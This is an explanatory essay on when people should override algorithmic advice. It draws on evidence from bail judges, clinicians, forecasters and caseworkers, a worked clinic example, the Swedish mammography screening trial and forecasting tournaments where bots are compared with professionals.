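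The reports showed some of the weaker judges' mistakes. These judges were less willing than the stronger ones to release defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people whom a pretrial officer had flagged with an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim, although both facts did predict misconduct. In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the two groups gave similar weight to the factors the score already covered. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts, mainly race.

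The groups also set different conditions. At the same level of risk, weaker judges were 9.9 points more likely to require money, although the report did not cover the defendant's finances. Stronger judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to set a drug or alcohol condition. These differences complicate the idea that stronger judges were better at predicting. Some may have had lower misconduct rates because supervision or treatment kept defendants out of trouble. If so, they knew something about what defendants needed as well as how risky those defendants were.

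Weaker judges also reacted to news that had little to do with the case in front of them. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released that person. Judges' release rate for other, unrelated defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, and the stronger ones barely changed. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. The extra jailing made no detectable difference to misconduct rates. A judge reacting this way might sincerely believe they knew something the model did not about several defendants.

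### The randomised trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), measured what a judge gains from seeing a score. Each new case got the next number in a sequence. Court staff worked out the Public Safety Assessment for every case, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes also heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and years in the community.

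Randomisation solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge gives 750 of them a signature bond (release without a deposit), and 200 of these commit a new crime. With the score, the judge gives 760 a signature bond, and 200 commit a new crime. The number who stay out of trouble on a signature bond therefore rises from 550 to 560. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, so about ten fewer of them faced cash bail unnecessarily when the judge saw the score. Researchers can work this out without knowing how anyone on cash bail would have behaved.

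Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this with 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when given the printout, but the judge's error rate did not change. The printout also did not clearly help the judge choose which recommendations to override.

The researchers also asked how the score would have done alone. In 357 hearings, the score recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. Each of those defendants who stayed out of trouble counts as a false alarm by the score. In 159 hearings, the judge imposed cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond. We can't know how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results for the score. Even so, the score would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge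 did, with no clear reduction in the number of people who got a signature bond and went on to commit a crime.

Whether the unaided judge or the score did better overall depends on how bad one considers needless cash bail compared with a signature bond followed by a new crime. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, the judge did better. Below that ratio the data do not show which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. For new violent crimes the judge did better from a ratio of 0.35 upwards, presumably because only 5% of defendants committed one, so almost all cash bail was needless by that standard. Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

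The full trial had similar results. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that the printout changed decisions somewhat. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of all defendants with a printout committed a new crime, compared with 27% of those without one, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly.

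They offer two likely reasons. One is that the score sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low risk scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that cash bail itself made little difference. By their estimate, only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect adviser could hardly have changed the crime rate. An organisation should therefore check that its decision affects the outcome before paying for advice on that decision.

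Local accuracy can also be poor outside Dane County. In Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), the same instrument's scores were poor at predicting missed court dates and fair at predicting new arrests, and they worked better for white people than for Native Americans. A high override rate in such a county may just mean that staff have noticed the scores are often wrong.

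### Why the two bail studies do not contradict each other

Most judges in one city did worse than a score, while a judge in one county did better than a score. The two studies differ in almost everything that matters, so they could both be right.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891 |
| Score recommended jail or cash bail in | 16% of cases | 36% of cases |
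| Defendants jailed, or given cash bail | 17% | 25% without the score, 26% with it |
| The judge's rival | The score, releasing as many people as the judge | The score's recommendations as issued |

The last row matters most. In the city, researchers set the score's cut-off to be exactly as strict as each judge, so only the ranking of defendants could make a difference. In Dane County, researchers used the recommendations unchanged, and these called for cash bail far more often than the judge did. A quarter of the defendants committed a new crime, so a rule that called for cash bail in 36% of cases was bound to produce many false alarms. The score might have looked better if it had recommended cash bail only as often as the judge set it, but the improvement would have been small if the score ranked defendants as badly as Griffin and colleagues suspect.

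The scores differed in quality. The city had built its own score from data on local defendants and updated it several times, and it ranked defendants almost as well as the machine-learning model did. Dane County used a national points system. The judges also differed in their chances to learn things the score left out. Dane County's judge could hear from both lawyers at the hearing, whereas the city's judges mostly decided from a form, almost always without the prosecutor present.

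A single judge presided over all the hearings in the Dane County analysis (Harvard Gazette, 2024). About one in ten judges in the city beat the score, and the Dane County judge may have been a similar exception, in which case a trial with ten judges could have gone the other way. Neither result necessarily holds in a third court. A court that wants to know whether its judges add anything needs to compare them with its own score twice, once at the cut-off it uses and once at the judges' own release rate.

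### Doctors, hiring managers and sales forecasters

An experimenter can test for contextual knowledge more directly by taking it away. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The model's predictions were based only on the X-ray. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made a correct decision more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the clinical history.

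Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own view, and treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. A doctor who sees a shadow, and then learns that the model also rates the patient as high-risk, has not necessarily found a second reason to worry. To use contextual knowledge well, people need some idea of which part of their judgement the model's prediction already reflects.

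Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers saw each applicant's result but could make exceptions and hire whomever they liked. Among managers who faced similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions had worse hires on average. If the exceptions had reflected good judgement of applicants, those managers should have had better hires. This counts against hiring managers' discretion as a whole, but it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. The link between frequent exceptions and worse decisions would also be a poor guide to bail, since the city's stronger and weaker judges overrode at similar rates.

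Evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. They also cite a study in which physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Physicians know a lot about drugs and have good reason to choose well for themselves and their families, so at least some of those departures may reflect expertise.

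Sales forecasts are easier to check because actual sales are known every month, whatever anyone decides. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies where staff adjusted the output of a statistical system. The adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help the most, and small ones often did harm. Downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction. Large adjustments probably helped more because planners rarely move a forecast far without a definite reason, such as a promotion or the loss of a big customer. They can make small adjustments without any reason, and may do so just to feel that they have done their job. The poorer results of upward adjustments suggest that planners were too optimistic about sales.

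Few studies show people catching a machine's mistakes in live use, but one examined a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the system to show call screeners some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they seem to have formed a view of the case that did not depend on the score.

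This is encouraging about human oversight, but it answers a narrower question than the bail studies do. It shows that the screeners could often tell when a score was badly off, but not that they could improve on a score that was working properly. An organisation may need people to catch bad scores even if they can't improve on sound ones, which is a reason not to abolish overrides as soon as a test shows that the average override does harm.

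### When overrides are scarce

If people treat too many cases as exceptions, one answer is to limit how often they may override the model. Some services already have a limit because each override uses up a scarce resource. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) study homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in an emergency shelter by default or in transitional housing, which is more stable but scarce.

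In their model, a caseworker has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of decisions. For each household, the caseworker sees how much an override would help and chooses whether to use one now or save it. The best policy is to override only when the gain exceeds a threshold, which is the expected value of keeping the override for later. With two decisions and one override left, the threshold is the average gain at the last decision. If half of all decisions offer no gain and the other half offer an extra six months of stable housing on average, the caseworker should use the override now only for a gain of more than three months.

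How often a good caseworker overrides depends on how unequal the gains are, not on their size. If every gain doubled, the threshold would double too, and the caseworker would choose the same households. When most overrides help a little and a few prevent a catastrophe, the caseworker should wait for those few. It makes sense to use overrides early if the gains are all fairly similar, since there is little to gain by waiting. By this logic, caseworkers should save overrides for broken legs.

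Records from St. Louis partly fit the model. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out of it. They also overrode more on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though the researchers caution that staffing and intake schedules could explain this calendar pattern. The researchers inferred the default rule statistically from past placements, so an "override" here means a departure from the usual pattern, not necessarily a deliberate rejection of advice.

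In the St. Louis case, caseworkers have two goals that can conflict, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in bail. Official policy gives priority to the most vulnerable household, but the agency judges caseworkers partly by whether households stay housed, which favours those who would benefit most. A caseworker who overrides the rule may know nothing that it leaves out and may just be pursuing the second goal. Pokharel and colleagues treat such overrides as improvements because their model measures total welfare, but someone who thinks the worst-off should come first would count some of them as failures. An organisation has to settle what the decision is for before it can test whether caseworkers who override the rule know something it leaves out.

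### Telling contextual knowledge from noise

An organisation that wants to know whether its staff really notice decisive facts that the model lacks can start by keeping a log. Each time someone overrides the model, they write down the fact that persuaded them and whether the model already has it, before anyone knows the outcome. If the model does have it, the person is only giving the fact a different weight, and the evidence on formulas suggests that the model's weight is usually right.

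Useful reasons for an override tend to be specific, checkable and strong enough to reverse a forecast. "The defendant starts a residential treatment programme tomorrow" is a candidate. "No telephone number" turned out to be close to worthless in the mid-Atlantic city, although it looks like a candidate too. Staff can learn which reasons are useful only by grouping overrides by reason and counting the outcomes. The outcomes of lenient overrides are easy to count, and the defendants they freed should be compared with people who had similar scores and whom other staff also released. Comparing them with everyone released would be unfair, because people released against a recommendation are riskier to begin with. In the city, their misconduct rate was 14.8 percentage points higher than that of low-risk defendants released as recommended. Testing harsh overrides requires either a comparison between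 strict and lenient colleagues who see similar cases or a trial like Dane County's.

It also helps to check whether overrides depend on events outside the case. Real knowledge about one case should not depend on what happened in the previous one. If refusals jump in the week after a scandal, or if an office overrides mostly on Mondays, something other than the client may be driving the decisions, though the St. Louis figures show why one should look for an innocent explanation first. A manager can also give the written reason to a colleague who has not seen the decision and ask whether it would persuade them. Agreement proves little, because two people can share a prejudice, but a reason that persuades nobody else is probably noise.

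Evaluating individuals takes much more data than evaluating reasons. Suppose a judge hears 500 cases and releases 415 people, about 15% of whom get into trouble. The standard error of that rate is about 1.8 percentage points, so an effect of 2.4 points, the average harm in the city, could easily be chance. Angelova and colleagues had up to three and a half years of records and still found most estimates for single judges too imprecise to rely on, so they report shares of judges and compare groups. A court that ranked its judges after one year and took away the discretion of the bottom half would be acting largely on luck. With more data, it is worth comparing each person with a formula that imitates them, because this requires only the person's past decisions and the outcomes, not a rival algorithm from outside.

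Once a reason has proved valid, the organisation can teach it to everyone or, if staff can record the underlying fact in the same way each time, add that fact to the model. For teaching, Angelova and colleagues suggest regular feedback on what released defendants who got into trouble had in common. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose a third option, in which an algorithm shows people a few of the most informative facts about a case instead of a recommendation, so that they can combine those facts with what only they know. In their simulation with house prices, choosing ten facts to suit each house cut errors by more than half compared with showing the same ten every time, and also did better than showing all 43. It would take a trial to find out whether judges or caseworkers would do as well as the simulated buyers.

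## Choosing between the person, the model and the two together

An organisation can leave the decision to the person, hand it to the model, or combine the two. A model may make better decisions overall than staff who have information it lacks, yet still miss cases they would have caught. In experiments, two judgements are often no better than one, but most organisations start by having the model advise and the person decide because they expect the combination to be better.

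### What the pooled experiments found

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. The experiments produced 370 comparisons on many different scales, so the researchers converted each into Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

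People with an AI system did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.07 to 0.39.

That second figure averages two opposite results. Where people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. The fake hotel reviews described earlier belong to the second group. The same researchers also asked people to classify bird photographs, using the same interface and an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%.

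Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result depended on that judgement. The arithmetic of overrides also supports this, because someone who is weak at the task will struggle to override the machine selectively enough.

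The result also depended on the kind of task. The combination did worse than the better party by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons involved creating, so that gain could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Creative work has routine parts that a model can take over, whereas in a decision the person and the model usually both answer the whole question, and only one answer can be used. So if a language model helps a judge draft rulings faster, that is little evidence about whether it should advise on bail.

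The review compares average performance, usually on a single measure of accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person involved may still make sense if that person catches rare but terrible errors. They also found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the review understates how well combinations can do. In its 74 papers, they found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with feedback. Combinations did slightly better than the better party alone with feedback (0.12) and slightly worse without it (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference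 was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

People may need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. But none of the experiments varied feedback at random, and the 0.30 is based on 24 comparisons. The criticism is also weaker for bail and child protection, where people get little feedback in practice, so the experiments without feedback may be more realistic.

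### Newer models, similar averages

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were purpose-built classifiers that are now old, and conversational models have improved much since. Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 update covers only generative AI, and they used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

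Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update also measured the AI alone. The others can show that a model helps people, but not that people add anything to the model. Those 171 comparisons came from 54 experiments. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models tested are older than those now on sale. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers call this finding exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

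The evidence in medicine has the same gap. In *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) reviewed models that read both medical images and text. Physicians diagnosed more accurately with these models than without them, but studies of the models alone gave conflicting results.

A person and a recent model together can still beat the model alone. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the American law-school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers picked questions so that the model was right on exactly 60%. People who also saw the model's reasoning scored 72.5%, because they accepted 89% of its correct answers and fixed almost half of its wrong ones. People who saw only its answers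 scored 48.5%. No group worked without the model, so the study cannot show that the combination also beat people alone. The model might also be right far more often on ordinary questions, so the result is weak evidence about them.

### A thousand patients

A clinic choosing between its doctors, its model and the two together needs to know where the doctors and the model make mistakes, and whether they make them on the same patients. Pooled averages don't give this information for a particular clinic. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an illness that needs treatment. A doctor and a model each classify every patient as ill or well, without seeing the other's answer.

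| | Both right | Only the doctor right | Only the model right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ill patients | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 900 well patients | 765 | 45 | 63 | 27 |

The doctor misses 20 ill patients (15 + 5) and would treat 90 well ones (63 + 27), which makes 110 errors. The model misses 15 and would treat 72 well patients, which makes 87 errors. A manager who looked only at these totals might let the model decide alone.

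If the clinic treats a patient only when both the doctor and the model classify them as ill, it misses the 30 ill patients whom at least one of them misclassified, but treats only the 27 well patients whom both misclassified. It makes 57 errors in total, about half as many as the doctor alone, although neither the doctor nor the model has become better at diagnosis.

But the errors are not equally bad. Say that a missed illness does as much harm as ten false alarms, and count the total harm in false alarms:

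| Rule | Ill patients missed | Well patients treated | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides | 20 | 90 | 110 | 290 |
| Model decides | 15 | 72 | 87 | 222 |
| Treat if both find illness | 30 | 27 | 57 | 327 |
| Treat if either finds illness | 5 | 135 | 140 | 185 |

The rule with the fewest errors now costs the most, and the rule with the most errors costs the least.

All four rules treat 867 of the patients identically, because the doctor and the model agree on them. Both are wrong about 32 of those patients, and no way of combining their answers will reveal these errors. The rules differ only in how they treat the 133 patients on whom the doctor and the model disagree. Only the doctor flags 73 of these patients as ill, and 10 of them are. Only the model flags the other 60, and 15 of them are ill.

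Treating a whole group is worthwhile if leaving its ill members untreated would do more harm than treating its well members. Suppose a missed illness does as much harm as *k* false alarms. The clinic should then treat the patients whom only the model finds ill when 15*k* is more than 45, so when *k* is above 3. It should treat those whom only the doctor finds ill when 10*k* is more than 63, so when *k* is above 6.3. Below 3, the clinic should therefore treat only the patients whom both find ill. Between 3 and 6.3, it should follow the model, and above 6.3, it should treat anyone whom either finds ill.

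The doctor alone is never the best choice here, because the model makes fewer errors of both kinds. But the doctor can still improve on the model's results. At a cost ratio of ten, adding the doctor's answer to the model's finds 10 more ill patients but also raises 63 more false alarms, and total cost falls from 222 to 185. The clinic would still have to judge whether that saving, equivalent to 37 false alarms, justifies having a doctor examine 1,000 patients.

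A third opinion that settled all 133 disagreements correctly would reduce the cost to 77. More realistically, a second doctor might correctly judge 80% of the ill patients and 80% of the well patients in dispute, which would reduce the cost to about 149. That saves the equivalent of 36 false alarms over 133 reviews, so the second doctor is worthwhile if each review costs less than about a quarter as much as a false alarm.

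These counts are less certain than they look. Among the 133 disagreements, the model is right 78 times and the doctor 55 times, and two equally good judges would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. For the ill patients the split is 15 to 10, and equally good judges would differ by at least that much about four times in ten. So even with 1,000 patients, the clinic has very little evidence about which of the two misses fewer illnesses, and those misses do most of the harm. It would learn more from a test set with many more ill patients than from another thousand patients from the waiting room, as long as it then reweighted the results to match the true rate of illness.

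The doctor also has to record an answer before seeing the model's. Otherwise some disagreements disappear because the doctor gave way, and the clinic can no longer tell who was right. (If both parties give probabilities instead of a yes or no, the clinic can weight the two estimates, a method that belongs with the question of how far to trust advice.)

### Dividing the cases

The rules in the example still require the doctor to examine everyone. A clinic that wants to save time can let the model decide the cases it finds clear and leave the rest to people. Cohen and colleagues worked out how this would perform on visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. People alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the model solved 60%. The best of the groups with AI help also reached about 60%. That group saw the probability the model gave to each possible answer.

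The researchers then applied a rule to that group's answers. If the model's first choice was much more probable than its second, the rule took the model's answer, and otherwise it kept the person's. Accuracy rose to 69.5%. The researchers calculated this figure from answers that 20 people had already given, so a live trial might well produce a smaller gain. The improvement is still plausible, because the people had rejected about a quarter of the model's correct answers, and the rule kept nearly all of them.

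A rule like this depends on the model's probabilities being reliable. If the model is sometimes certain and wrong, nobody reviews those errors. In the invented clinic, the model misses 15 ill patients, and the clinic would have to find out how many of them the model had rated as clearly well. The clinic would also have to keep sending a random sample of the "clear" cases to a doctor to find mistakes among them.

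The second way to divide the cases is to have people decide all of them, but show advice only where it is likely to help. In data from an earlier experiment, people's first estimate of a defendant's risk was strictly more accurate than the algorithm's 36% of the time. When those people saw the algorithm's estimate, they made their own worse in about a third of cases. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a second model on past human estimates to predict when advice would improve an estimate. In their experiment, 1,096 online workers each estimated the chance that 50 defendants would break the terms of their release. Workers gave a first estimate for each defendant, and in one group the second model then determined whether they saw the algorithm's estimate.

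That group saw advice on 37% of defendants. The table gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better and large errors are penalised heavily.

| Group | Score | Share of advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 | |
| Advice on every case | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| Advice at random moments | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Advice when the second model predicted a benefit | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Advice exactly when the algorithm was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72.3% |
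| The algorithm alone | about 0.80 | |

People accepted advice far more readily when it was rare, even when its timing was random. They apparently learned to skim past advice that came with every case. Good timing also helped, but the gain over constant advice was small, and the group given well-timed advice still did slightly worse than the algorithm alone. The fifth group beat the algorithm, but no real system could copy it, because the researchers used the true outcomes to choose when to show advice.

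Well-timed advice also changed which errors people made. Compared with the group that always saw advice, these workers wrongly expected violations from fewer of the defendants who kept to their terms (23% against 38%), but missed more of those who broke them (51% against 42%). Noti and Chen had trained their second model to improve accuracy, without weighting one type of error more heavily than the other. The resulting trade-off might be acceptable or even welcome in a bail court, but it would probably be disastrous in a sepsis ward. Anyone who builds such a system should train it from the start to account for the relative harm of each type of error.

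The third way, which follows from the example of the invented clinic, is to send disagreements to a second person. It saves no time on first readings, because the doctor and the model still have to answer every case. It suits decisions where errors are serious and a second look is easy, such as reading an X-ray again. It also relieves the first doctor of weighing the model's view, which radiologists did badly in the experiment described earlier. The second person will do better if they don't know which answer came from the model. They should also have some information or training that the first doctor and the model lack, since otherwise they are likely to repeat the first doctor's mistakes.

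An organisation can combine these approaches. A model might clear the obvious cases, one person might decide the middle ones, and two people might review the most worrying ones. Swedish hospitals have tested something close to this on about 106,000 women.

### Reading mammograms in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women between 40 and 74 to breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each set of images, but breast radiologists are scarce. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the MASAI trial used a model to sort the images by risk and mark suspicious areas for the radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the model scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a 10, so no woman's result came from the model alone.

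Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. The arrangement reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, which implies that roughly one examination in eight still had two readings.

Detecting more cancers is not enough to show that screening has improved, since it might just mean recalling more women. The researchers therefore chose as their main measure interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. They tend to be aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

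| | With the model | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the new arrangement did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded narrowly, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The 12% drop reported in headlines could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the new arrangement found a larger share of cancers, and it did so without any increase in false alarms.

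Going by the percentages, screening found about 338 cancers with the model and 262 without it. That is 76 more, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some were probably dangerous tumours caught one screening round early, and others may have grown too slowly ever to do harm, but two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish them.

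The study compared two complete ways of working, so it cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the marks on the images. It also had no group in which the model decided alone, so it could not test whether the single radiologist adds anything for the women with the lowest scores. A similar or better result with 44% less work was still reason enough for health services to act. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to use the method.

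The trial is the best field evidence for dividing cases by risk, but it depended on several conditions that a court or a child-protection office may lack. The model and the radiologists looked at the same images, and the resource being rationed, an extra reading by a radiologist, was well defined and fairly cheap. Biopsies and follow-up eventually showed who had cancer, including among women whom the radiologists had cleared, whereas a bail court can't observe what the defendants it detains would have done if released.

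### How long a human lead lasts

If the right arrangement depends on whether the person or the model is better alone, it can change over time. Forecasting tournaments have compared the two more regularly than any hospital or court. The platform Metaculus pays professional forecasters with strong records in its contests to answer the same questions as AI systems built by outside developers and its own staff. The questions concern events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, so nobody can look up the answers.

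For each comparison, Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one and does the same for the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
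| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a year the bots seemed to be getting no closer to the professionals, and if anything to be falling behind. Then, between the middle of 2025 and spring 2026, they closed nearly the whole gap. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI systems might pass the professionals by the middle of 2027. By the summer of 2026 the remaining difference was far too small to distinguish from luck. The professionals still held the top four places in Metaculus's individual rankings, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

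An organisation that tested its forecasters against a model in June 2025 would have correctly concluded that the forecasters were much better and should have the final say. The pooled experiments suggest that combining people and models works best in this situation. A year later, the forecasters and the model would have been equally good. If the trend continues, the model will soon be better, and letting the forecasters overrule it will be the arrangement that does worst in those experiments. The forecasters would have lost no skill, and nothing in their daily work would have alerted them to the change.

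A person and a model that perform equally well overall can still gain a lot from each other if they are good at different things. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by more. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number, and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. There were only 21 numerical and 9 multiple-choice questions, so it is too early to divide the work on that basis. Adding more advisers doesn't always help. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, while the ten best were nearly level with them.

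Other comparisons also find that human forecasters have lost their lead, at least on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a separate test against superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench's questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are unlike the novel problems with little data that clients bring. It adds that the AI systems may partly be repackaging betting-market prices. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. But its first objection applies to any benchmark, so a test on a clinic's own patients is better than any tournament.

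Someone making a decision needs to know what will happen if they choose one course or another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, reports that researchers found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions, and that experts still think the systems trail the best human forecasters on them. With a septic patient, for example, forecasting that the patient will probably die is different from forecasting how the patient would do with another litre of fluid. A hospital that tests a system only on forecasts of death could rely on it too early for forecasts about treatment.

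An organisation can keep a fixed set of past cases with known outcomes that the model has never seen, and run each new version on it before switching. It also needs new answers from staff who haven't seen the model's answers, because staff accuracy may change too. The invented clinic would then redraw its table of agreements and disagreements, and might find that its rule for the 133 disputed patients no longer holds. If a new version missed half as many illnesses, for example, the doctor would catch only about 5 ill patients whom the model missed, instead of 10. At a cost ratio of ten, catching them would no longer be worth 63 false alarms, so the clinic should follow the model.

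## Choosing the form of advice: answers, second opinions, questions and critiques

An organisation that has a person and a model work on the same case must decide what the person sees and when. The same medical model can recommend one treatment, list several, warn against the worst, comment on a plan the doctor has already written, or ask questions. Researchers have compared most of these forms, usually with written cases that experts had marked in advance. The results did not always match what the designers expected.

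### A chatbot without instructions

The simplest arrangement is to give people a conversational model and let them work out how to use it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a study of 50 American physicians in late 2023. All had their usual reference sources, and half also had GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. Everyone had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. For each case they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

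Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, yet the physicians gained almost nothing from using it. The researchers had revised the prompt for the model-alone runs several times, whereas the physicians had no training in using GPT-4 and typed whatever they liked. The trial doesn't show whether they asked poor questions or disregarded good answers.

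*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a better result from a similar trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage a patient as new information arrived in stages. The best plan in such cases depends on circumstances. A lump in the lung might call for an immediate biopsy in a patient who is unlikely to return, but only for repeat scans in one who has little time to live. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and the model alone 43.7%. Markers gave points for good suggestions but did not deduct any for bad ones, which favours long answers. After the researchers adjusted for length, the physicians' estimated gain from the model fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. The share of answers that could have caused severe harm was about the same with the model (7.7%) as without it (7.5%).

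The two trials may have had different results because their tasks differed. A doctor can add a chatbot's good idea to a management plan, but a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis has to abandon it to benefit from the chatbot's advice. That would fit the pooled finding that people and AI combine better when they create something than when they choose between answers. But this explanation is a guess, because the trials also used different cases and marking schemes.

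### Two opinions side by side

Several of the same researchers then built a method of working with the model into the system, so that doctors didn't have to invent their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with a long system prompt. The doctor and the model each assessed the case. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and the doctor could argue with the system before giving a final answer. The model assessed the case first for 27 of the physicians. The other 43 wrote down their own answers before pasting them into the system with the case.

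The cases and the marking scheme were the ones Goh and colleagues had used.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own answers, before any AI | 75% |
| Physician and model, model first | 85% |
| Physician and model, physician first | 82% |
| Model alone | 87% or 90% |

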